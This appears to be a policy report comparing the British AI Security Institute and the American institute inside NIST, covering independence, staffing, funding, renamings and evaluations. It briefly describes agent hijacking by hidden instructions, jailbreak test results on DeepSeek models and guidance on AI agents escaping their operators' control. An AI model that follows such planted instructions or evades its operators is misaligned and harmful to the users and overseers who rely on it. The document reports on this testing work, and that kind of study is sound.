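People could be angry about the leak without doubting the forecasts. The office had spent fifteen years building a reputation for analysis and candour, but here it had failed to keep information secret. A similar mistake could be worse for an AI safety institute, because developers might stop giving it their models. A small body that leaves its parent organisation also has to arrange some of the services the parent used to provide, such as computer security, and may have only a few people to do it.

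### Separate premises

The British office's move is the clearest example here of a body changing buildings while trying to establish its independence, but it is weak evidence that the building mattered. The office also gained a new head and a statute at around the same time, and any of these changes might have reassured people. The comparative studies that use Gilardi's index can't show whether location matters either, because none of the index's 21 items covers it.

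A separate building could make an institute more independent in practice by reducing casual contact. Gilardi and Maggetti count frequent contact with politicians as a sign of dependence, and a minister is less likely to drop in on an office across town. But ministers can still phone the staff, and the institute's computers may still run on the ministry's network. Anyone worried about interference would therefore need to know who can read draft reports before publication, wherever the staff work.

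Distance also has drawbacks. Ministers may forget about an institute they never see, and an institute far from universities and AI companies will find it harder to recruit. A separate address is at least easy for outsiders to check, unlike most safeguards. That also means a government could make an institute look independent just by renting it an office.

### The agencies that people remember

The transport safety board and the British forecaster are well known partly because they lasted. People rarely cite an agency that closed after three years as a model, even if it had a fixed-term director and its own building. The histories of surviving agencies can therefore make a design look more effective than it was.

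Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments create 100 agencies and give 80 of them strong statutes. Twenty agencies eventually become respected, and 16 of those have strong statutes. Of the 80 that fail to win respect, 64 have strong statutes. The share is 80% in both groups, so the statute makes no difference in this example. Someone who studied only the respected agencies would find that 80% had a strong statute and might recommend one to every agency.

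The independence of the Financial Services Authority, Britain's former financial regulator, did not make up for its poor judgement about the banks. Gilardi and Maggetti describe the agency as independent both on paper and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff and considerable powers. But critics blamed its lenient approach for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and the government later broke it up.

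This problem affects the comparative studies less than the histories, because the studies include obscure and weak agencies. Gilardi even included cases in which a government had created no agency. But Hanretty and Koop needed a record of several chief executives to measure an agency's independence well, so their method works best for long-established agencies.

A fairer test would follow every agency of a given type that governments created in a given period, including those that later closed or merged. Researchers could do this for the AI safety institutes founded since 2023, because there are few of them. They would need to record each institute's appointment rules, budget and location now, before anyone knows which will succeed.

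## Case report: the United Kingdom's newly built unit

The British institute had no long-established parent agency to lend it credibility. Ball (2026) notes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) only in 2023. The department was about as new as the institute it housed, so the founders relied instead mainly on the prime minister's backing and the people they could hire.

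### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which started work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 published in The Indian Express, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the report, Sunak recalls that the pace of development had surprised even them. He announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park.

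The companies that the institute would test had helped persuade the prime minister to set it up. Their involvement probably made them more willing to cooperate, but people who distrust the industry could take it as a sign that ministers never meant the institute to cause developers much trouble.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute a limited role. The institute would not regulate anyone, declare any model "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. These limits meant it could not be blamed for certifying a dangerous model, and they made cooperation less risky for developers. The paper made a bolder claim about why a government should do the work, arguing that only governments could run tests related to national security because those tests require very sensitive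 knowledge.

The government also drew on the standing of Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. It asked him to lead an international report on the science of AI risk, advised by a panel of representatives from the countries at the summit, and had the institute house his secretariat. This brought the institute into contact with leading academics. But Bengio and the panel were responsible for the report, not the institute's tests, so their involvement gave other scientists little reason to trust those tests.

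Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, helped found the institute and is its chair. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, had been a senior official in the prime minister's private office, according to his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Between them, they knew the industry and how to get decisions from Downing Street. Some of the technical work also carried over from the taskforce, whose head of safety went on to lead the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

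### Staff, pay and money

In an early appeal to recruits, the AI Security Institute described itself as "a startup in government" with over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It has grown quickly since then, but published figures for its size disagree. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a vacancy notice from March 2026, gives around 250 staff. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a notice from that June, gives about 200, more than 100 of them technical. The Indian Express reported roughly 100 employees in May, which may count only technical staff. The gap between 250 and 200 could come from rounding or a different way of counting, so it is weak evidence that the institute shrank.

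Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Indian Express. The deputy director who runs recruitment, finance and security earns between £81,000 and £117,800, and the director between £100,000 and £162,500. A technical specialist can therefore earn more than a manager several grades higher would normally expect. The institute also keeps some jobs outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and technology staff, according to a summer 2026 notice (the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead*).

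Even £145,000 is far below what the best researchers can earn in industry, and many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, came to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. A recruitment team looks for people who would not normally consider working for a government, and the institute's managers are supposed to leave a post empty rather than make a mediocre hire. But security requirements can narrow the field, as when applicants to run the recruitment team already needed clearance, which ruled out most people working at AI companies.

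Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and mentions a government grant of £240 million in 2025. The Indian Express puts the government's total backing at £360 million. These totals probably cover different periods. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of spending at the current rate.

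Salaries take up less of this money than one might expect from the talk of competing with Silicon Valley. If all 200 staff earned £145,000, their pay would be £29 million a year, or 44% of the budget, before pensions and taxes. Most of them must earn less, which leaves a large share for computing power and outside research.

Individual departures give only a rough idea of turnover. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on its strategy for two years, left in October 2026 to run a charity, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026). Employers announce new chief executives but seldom new junior engineers, so such cases can't establish how many people leave each year or how many of them join developers.

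The AI Security Institute's staff work in a government building on Parliament Square, a short walk from Downing Street. The vacancies on its careers page in October 2026 were also in London. The location keeps its testers close to ministers and to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in the city and has lost staff to the institute.

### People from AI companies

Hiring from the leading developers helped the institute win their trust, according to an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Engineers at a company are probably quicker to accept criticism from someone whose work they know, and a tester who used to work there knows whom to call about a fault. Bradley, in the same article, attributes the institute's success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. Neither he nor the article's writer is neutral, since he helped build the institute and she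 holds a fellowship that bears Google's name. Still, developers keep giving the institute their models, and the quality of its staff is probably one reason.

Hogarth had the most obvious conflict of interest, because he was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as if it might soon be worth $900 billion. A stake worth £10,000 at the earlier price would have grown to as much as £2.25 million, before allowing for shares issued to later investors. Hogarth told The New York Times that he had a mortgage and that the choice had been "expensive" but right.

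He couldn't have known how much he was giving up, but he knew the shares might make him rich. The sale was therefore a fairly good costly signal, since a chair who had taken the job to help his investments would have had little reason to sell. Outsiders can't tell from the sale whether he has other interests in the industry. A public register of the leaders' investments, updated every year, would let them check.

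The same problem can arise among more junior staff. People who have worked for an AI company often own shares in it. An institute could ask them to sell the shares, or it could keep them from working on their old employer's models. In a small team, however, the person who used to work on a model may be the one most likely to find its faults.

Staff members' future jobs are harder to deal with. Some staff call their time at the institute a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. A tester who hopes to join a developer in two years has a reason not to annoy it. The same hope could also make the tester more thorough, because a developer might want to hire whoever found the most faults in its model. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude, so its staff do not seem to be ignoring problems to protect their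 careers. But it often reports faults privately, so outsiders can't tell whether it has softened any of those reports.

Staff undergo security checks and must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty and impartiality. Under the government's general rules on business appointments, officials who leave may need approval for a new job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a temporary ban on lobbying. Those rules suit officials who might exploit contacts in a ministry, but they do less to stop testers from using what they learned at the institute in a new job, such as how a rival's unreleased model fails. A waiting period would help, because that knowledge goes out of date quickly, but a long one would discourage good researchers from joining.

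Sunak argued for the institute by saying that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". A critic could reply that an institute full of former employees of those companies comes close to letting the companies do so. The best defence of hiring them is that a government without such people would have to rely on what the companies told it.

The earlier formula can illustrate this trade-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers expect a team without industry experience to find 40% of dangers and publish 90% of what it finds. If experienced recruits raise the share found to 80%, but readers' suspicions lower the share published to 60%, the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean report still falls from 6.6% to 5.5%. The recruits would do more harm than good only if readers expected the team to publish less than 45% of what it finds. Developers and scientists are unlikely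 to be that suspicious, although a campaign group might be.

### Close to the prime minister, without a statute

The institute began as a directorate, or internal division, of DSIT and was not established by an act of Parliament. Its staff are therefore civil servants, and ministers decide where in government it sits.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The Foundation Model Taskforce starts work |
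| November 2023 | It becomes the AI Safety Institute, inside DSIT, with Oliver Ilott as its first director |
| February 2025 | The government renames it the AI Security Institute |
| Autumn 2025 | Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, becomes interim director |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolishes DSIT and takes the institute into his own office |
| August 2026 | Henry de Zoete becomes director |

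Labour had planned to make the institute more independent. Soon after the party took office in 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told technology companies that a coming bill would turn it into an "arm's length" body, eWeek reported. In March 2025 a minister still hoped to legislate on the most powerful models, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But in July, when an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, the same minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). When a peer asked in October about binding regulatory functions, the minister who answered stressed the institute's scientific research (also on Parallel Parliament).

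On the index that Gilardi used for regulators, the institute would score zero for the director's term and for its source of funding. The director's job notice mentions an expected minimum of three years in the post, but this is not part of the contract.

Burnham moved the institute in his first week and needed no new law to do so. Responsibility for it went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). The move brought the institute closer to the centre of power but caused disruption. One consultant told Ball that he did not expect to get any work done with the government before September or October. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. In November the AI Security Institute's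 website still described it as part of DSIT, which no longer existed.

Members of Parliament also found the institute hard to reach. In July the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff, and in September the committee wrote to the new director to complain that nobody had confirmed the request until that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The reorganisation may explain the delay, but a body with a statutory duty to report to Parliament would have found it harder to leave a committee waiting almost two months.

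The institute has had three directors in less than three years, which would suggest political influence by Hanretty and Koop's measure of turnover. Although de Zoete was appointed a month after Burnham took office, the new prime minister probably didn't prompt the change of director, because the institute had advertised the job in June, before he took office, and Beaumont had only ever been an interim director. Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), and Ilott had left for a promotion.

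De Zoete's political ties are outside the governing party. He advised a Conservative education secretary and worked for the campaign to leave the European Union, Trendall (2026) reports in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He was also Sunak's adviser on AI and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. A Labour government's willingness to employ him suggests that ministers valued his experience more than his party connections. But because he helped to design the institute he now directs, he may be slower than an outsider to see its faults.

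The institute's closeness to Downing Street is part of its appeal to recruits. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), another vacancy notice, advertises "direct lines to No. 10". For about a year, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so a serious finding could reach the prime minister quickly.

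Her two jobs also mixed testing with promotion. When she stepped back from both in September 2026 for personal reasons, the AI minister thanked her for building the institute and for setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Ilott's new job likewise made him responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the institute. Since July the institute has answered to the same office as a taskforce meant to spread the use of AI and help the economy grow.

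Promoting AI was part of the plan from the beginning, since the founding paper predicted that safer models would lead to wider adoption. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) likewise presents spending on AI security as a way to give investors confidence. Ministers may be right that safety and promotion support each other over time, but the two conflict when a test finds a serious fault in a model whose developer is about to announce a large British investment. The American Atomic Energy Commission faced the same conflict, although it had far more power over the nuclear industry than the institute has over AI developers.

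In late November 2026 the institute's directors sent Prime Minister Burnham their letter on the growing risks of AI. He had asked them to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He told MPs that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 the following year. The institute can evidently get a warning to the top of government. But the letter supported the international agreement Burnham was calling for, so its publication is weak evidence that the institute could publish a warning he did not want published.

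### From safety to security

Peter Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the announcement, reprinted by the defence trade association ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established*, the name would reflect a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a letter later that month, filed in the UK Parliament's papers as *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous eighteen months. He had set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and he expected the institute to work closely with the defence ministry's scientists.

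This gave security officials practical reasons to work with the institute. The Home Office got research on crimes it was already trying to prevent, and defence scientists got colleagues who could test the newest models. Beaumont's arrival from GCHQ later that year seemed to confirm the new direction and would probably strengthen ties with the intelligence agencies, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The institute had no long-established parent agency, but it could now benefit from some of GCHQ's reputation for technical skill and secrecy.

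It is hard to say how much the name itself contributed. Security was already within the institute's scope in 2023, and ministers could have ordered the same partnerships under the old name. Intelligence officials seldom say in public whom they trust, so the evidence is mostly appointments and joint projects. Bradley told CEPA that the partnership with the American government was "very robust" because both countries belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance that Britain belonged to long before the institute existed.

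Some researchers and campaigners saw the change as a retreat. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the partnership with defence scientists as a turn towards military and security uses of AI, and warned that advanced models have weaknesses that could endanger national security. The concern is that an institute with military partners may find it awkward to report that a model is too unreliable for military use. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a shift from making AI reliable and ethical to fighting AI-related crime. The founding paper had listed bias, discrimination and effects on democracy among the institute's first subjects, but the examples given with the new name included none of them. People who cared most about those harms therefore had less reason to believe the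 institute represented their concerns.

The OECD, by contrast, says the new name reflects a broader mandate covering both safety and security. Both descriptions are partly right, because the institute took on more work on crime while the government gave less prominence to social harms.

The institute's research narrowed less than its new name suggests. It still studies whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, and in October 2026 it was recruiting for a team on "human influence". It and its partners have also provided over £27 million to fund more than 60 outside teams studying alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose researchers have criticised the government for not giving the UK institute more power, recently called the UK institute's work "world-leading". This suggests that the institute did not lose much respect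 among researchers who follow it closely when its name changed. People who know only the name may reasonably assume that it now works mainly on defence and crime.

The new name at least kept the initials AISI, which probably limited the confusion. Even the institute's staff took time to adjust, and its March 2026 vacancy notice still used the old name more than a year after the change.

### What another country could copy

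The British made several choices at about the same time, so it is impossible to separate the effects of high pay, a well-connected chair and a generous budget. But some of these choices are much easier to copy than others.

Higher pay for specialists is among the easiest steps to take. Thirty testers at the top British rate would cost £4.35 million a year before pensions and taxes, a little over half the budget of the American institute. A small country could afford this if it kept the team small, though its finance ministry may object that technical staff will earn more than their managers. At almost no cost to the government, a new institute can also ask its leaders to sell their shares in developers, publish a list of their interests and promise not to certify any model as safe.

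The British institute has released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and researchers around the world use it. A new institute can start with the same software and spend its money on tests that others have neglected. But using Inspect well takes skill, and developers will judge the new institute by what its own staff do with it.

Other governments, including Germany's, have begun to study the British example. Leung went to Australia in 2025 to meet officials, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This might suit a government that can't recruit enough testers, but that government would then depend on British findings and on Britain's willingness to share them.

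Being first helped the British institute most with recruitment. In 2023, researchers who wanted to test the most advanced models for a government had very few places to go. Institutes in other countries now compete for the same people, and the British one can attract them with its reputation. Hiring early probably also helped it do the good work that some developers say attracted them.

Developers may also have less patience for newcomers. Their first agreement with a government institute gave them expertise they lacked, but a twelfth would mean more meetings and another place where secrets could leak. CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. A new institute therefore needs to offer something the British do not, such as tests in a language that British staff don't speak or knowledge of a local industry.

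Other advantages were specific to Britain. Few countries have a leading AI developer in their capital, or an intelligence agency with GCHQ's experience and close ties to Washington. Sunak's personal interest was partly luck, but a government could get some of the same benefit by giving the institute's head the right to brief the prime minister.

The lack of a statute helped at first because ministers could set up the institute without waiting for Parliament. It has also been less dangerous than the theory of delegation might suggest, since the institute has outlasted two of the prime ministers it has served, one from each main party, and its funding has grown. Industry has supported that growth. The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute before the 2026 budget and described the institute as one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally (*Budget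 Bytes*, 2026).

But all three prime ministers wanted the institute to succeed. A future prime minister who found its warnings inconvenient could move it again, replace its director or cut its budget, and no law would prevent this. A country that copies the British model should build the team quickly, then put the institute's funding and its right to publish into law while the country's leaders still support it.

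## Case report: the United States institute inside NIST

Britain built its institute from scratch, while the United States put its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that dates from 1901. Most of NIST's work is measurement. It keeps official time with atomic clocks, and it sells jars of peanut butter whose composition it has measured precisely, so that food laboratories can check their instruments. Its computer security standards bind federal agencies, and many companies follow them voluntarily.

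### What NIST was known for

NIST had already tested products that companies did not have to submit. For years, developers of face-recognition software have sent it their programs, and it publishes the results under the developers' names. In 2019 it reported on 189 programs, many of which wrongly matched Asian and Black faces more often than white ones. Developers have kept taking part, presumably because buyers look at the rankings. An AI safety institute would also want companies to come back after an embarrassing result.

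NIST had also earned respect for the way it chose encryption standards. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new cipher. They attacked one another's designs in public for several years, and NIST then chose a design by two Belgians.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, expected the institute to benefit from this history. Its *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues that the institute was well placed because of NIST's neutrality, independence and global reputation for sound standards. The committee also wanted secure funding for full-time researchers and computing power, and pointed out that Britain had announced an initial £100 million. It wanted the institute's own staff, not outside volunteers, to lead the most sensitive work.

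NIST is only partly independent. Its director is a presidential appointee who works under the commerce secretary, a cabinet member. Politicians had mostly left the agency's scientists alone by custom, but no law required the next administration to do the same.

Some of NIST's reputation passed to the institute at once. More than 200 outside organisations joined its consortium, and NIST published their statements of support. The head of BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, praised the agency's track record, and a Japanese start-up, Citadel AI, was among the first members. New members of a government consortium are unlikely to criticise the agency, so their praise is weak evidence. The chip maker AMD had based its AI strategy on NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and an association of financial firms had built its cybersecurity assessments on NIST's work. This is stronger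 evidence, because both had put effort into using NIST's guidance.

### The random-number standard

NIST's record also included a serious failure. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, and in 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate such numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had promoted one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG.

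This generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. It starts with a secret number *s*, derives its output from *sQ* and derives its next secret number from *sP*. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they can reconstruct *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the few digits the generator leaves out. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and lets them predict everything the generator produces from then on. Anyone who doesn't know *d* has no practical way to find it.

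Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013 The New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness. NIST replied that it would never knowingly weaken a standard. Even if people believed this, NIST looked incompetent, because its cryptographers had let a more expert agency steer them.

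Within days, NIST advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment. Its outside advisers then asked a group of experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, to review what had gone wrong. In 2014 the advisers recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be free to reject the NSA's advice. NIST removed the generator from the standard and later published its rules for developing such standards, including how it works with the NSA.

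Cryptographers' later behaviour is better evidence that NIST regained their trust than anything NIST said. When NIST opened another competition in 2016, for encryption that could resist quantum computers, researchers from many countries entered, and the first standards followed in 2024. The NSA regained less trust. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected two NSA-designed ciphers after experts from allied countries objected, partly because of the 2013 affair.

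The affair over the random-number standard doesn't seem to have kept developers or foreign partners away from the AI institute. But the institute now works with the NSA. In October 2026 the two agencies and America's civilian cybersecurity agency jointly published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This kind of guidance carries little of the earlier danger, because any engineer can judge whether limiting an agent's network access is sensible. A finding that rests on classified knowledge of weapons is more like the random-number standard, because outsiders have to trust whoever supplied the classified part.

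### Open meetings and confidential tests

The founding announcement (NIST, 2023) opened the consortium to any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. By March 2026 it had more than 290 members, according to slides NIST (2026) prepared for its advisers. The institute also followed NIST's usual procedure for issuing guidance. For example, it released draft advice on making automated evaluations valid and reproducible, and took public comments until the end of March 2026.

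The institute did inherit from NIST a way to consult hundreds of organisations, and members already knew what joining a NIST consortium involved.

The institute also inherited NIST's obligations. In December 2023, weeks after the founding, leaders of the House science committee from both parties complained that NIST had announced no competitive process for research grants connected with the institute. Press reports named the think tank RAND as a likely recipient. The committee's leaders also doubted the quality of AI safety research, much of which had not been peer reviewed. They were holding a new institute to the standards of a century-old agency, much as stakeholders in the Finnish mergers expected more of the new bodies than of the old ones. An unknown office might have drawn less scrutiny, but Congress would also have had less reason to trust it with grants.

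NIST did not extend its usual openness to tests of unreleased models. Its agreements with developers provide for confidential sharing of results, so that developers can fix weaknesses in their safeguards before attackers learn about them. This makes sense for security, but it means that NIST's practice of debating its work in public does the least to support the work people most need to believe. The face-recognition tests didn't have this problem, because publishing an error rate doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

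### Measuring AI models

NIST was good at measurement but had no long record of testing whether a chatbot could help build a weapon. Its scientists could help decide how many trials a test needs or how to report uncertainty. The institute turned to other agencies for knowledge of particular dangers. It leads a taskforce that includes the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the NSA.

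The institute's later technical work suggests the combination was productive. Its staff studied agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions trick an AI agent into working for an attacker. They built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that keeps modifying its attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. Ordinary tests use a fixed set of attacks, so they often make a model look more secure than it would be against a persistent attacker.

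It is hard to tell how much of this skill came from NIST. The institute works in the same building as experienced measurement scientists and shares their statistical tradition, but it also hired AI researchers who could have done similar work elsewhere. The British institute developed strong tests without a host like NIST. NIST probably contributed more to the institute's care with statistics than to its ability to attack a model.

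### The difficulty of hiring

In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. At OpenAI he had helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he later founded a research group that tested models for dangerous abilities. The report's anonymous sources said staff feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry that AI could cause human extinction, would damage the agency's objectivity.

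The Commerce Department named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety the following month, and no wave of resignations became public. Even so, the dispute shows a drawback of placing a new institute inside an established agency. His appointment would have impressed most researchers who worked on advanced models, but some of his new colleagues saw it as a threat to a reputation they had spent their careers building. The British institute avoided this problem because it had no existing staff.

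The White House removed Collin Burns as director within days of his appointment in April 2026, after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report described in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Conflicts of interest are a reasonable concern, but Britain dealt with them by having its institute's chair sell his shares. Disqualifying everyone who has worked at a leading developer rules out many of the people who know most about the models. Recruits may conclude that the test is political if the government objects only to experience at a company it is quarrelling with.

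Pay is a more ordinary obstacle to hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He hoped to attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase some British staff also use. NIST's reputation had evidently not solved the problem, since in March 2026 it ended a presentation to its advisers by asking how it could recruit AI researchers faster.

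### Ten million dollars

The institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. This is less than 1% of what NIST spends, and far less than the advisory committee had in mind when it compared the institute with research centres with budgets of about $100 million. The figure somewhat understates the institute's resources, because NIST supplies lawyers and buildings, and other agencies lend experts, but this support cannot give the institute a permanent team.

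Congress passed the first of those budgets under President Joe Biden, whose administration founded the institute, so the underfunding began before Donald Trump's second term. A prestigious host may have made the institute easier to underfund, since it could open with NIST's name and office space before it had funding for enough testers.

A bill to put the institute into law would double its budget to $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. That is a mildly encouraging sign of respect from a company whose models the institute tests,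 but OpenAI gives up nothing by asking, and a company facing demands for regulation may prefer a better-funded voluntary tester.

### Agreements with developers

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Under them, it would get access to major new models before and after release, and could work with the companies on research into risks. The institute was less than a year old, but the announcement, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, referred to the agency's "more than 120-year legacy" in measurement.

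The agreements also exempt government testers from the companies' usual terms of service, which forbid customers from trying to break a model's safeguards. Testers have to try this to do their job properly.

By June 2026 the institute had made further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives. Developers therefore continued to cooperate with the institute after the administration that began the partnerships had left office.

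NIST's reputation may have reassured the companies' lawyers, especially about trade secrets. But developers also gave models to the British institute, which had no long-established agency behind it, so a well-known host can't have been essential. American companies have another reason to cooperate with a tester in the Commerce Department, which controls exports. In June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute over the Pentagon's use of its models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The article doesn't connect the institute to the restrictions, but a company would find it hard to refuse the institute access when another part of the same department could block its sales abroad, so the growing number of agreements is poor evidence of how much developers trust the testers.

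### New names, new duties

Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

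The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but its new duties were more openly national. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it also compares American models with those of "adversary" countries, looks for foreign influence in them, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The first priority its chief of staff presented in March 2026 was to spread the use of AI through the American economy.

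Readers of the centre's reports now had to consider whether it was testing American products or promoting them. NIST had always existed partly to help American industry, which benefits from accurate measurements. But a centre that promotes American AI would find it awkward to announce that an American model was dangerous, a conflict of interest that a laboratory doesn't have when it certifies a kilogram weight.

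The centre's latest name followed the September 2026 order on "super intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists already use the term for an AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task. The name is awkward for an agency whose job is exact definition, because a foreign official seeing it for the first time might reasonably think that the centre studies machines that don't yet exist.

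### Testing Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the centre published its first such report that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that model were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

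Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The scientists' report was more careful. It called its results preliminary, said its measurements had known limitations and said it was not claiming that any model was better in general, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Few people who heard the secretary's version would have read the disclaimers. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) presented the report as part of a "tech war" and highlighted its phrase "adversary AI".

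Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused the agency of disguising protectionism as science. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argued that the report blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running its model on one's own computer, which doesn't require sending data anywhere. He also objected that the centre had tested for Chinese government narratives but not for American bias, and had used private benchmarks that nobody else could check.

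The first objection matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model, and the second matters to anyone who wants to know how far political bias is a specifically Chinese problem. The third has a good answer, which is that keeping the questions private prevents developers from training their models on them. That answer would be more convincing if another institute could inspect the private questions. Hartford was wrong to say that the centre had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because one of the four American models was gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. He makes models with their safeguards removed, so he has his own reasons to dislike a report that treats weak safeguards as a danger.

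The centre's later reports are harder to dismiss as propaganda:

| Model tested | Report | Findings that favoured American models | Findings that favoured the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Better at most cyber and software tasks; Kimi heavily censored in Chinese | Kimi beat all three American models on one mathematics benchmark and was relatively uncensored in English |
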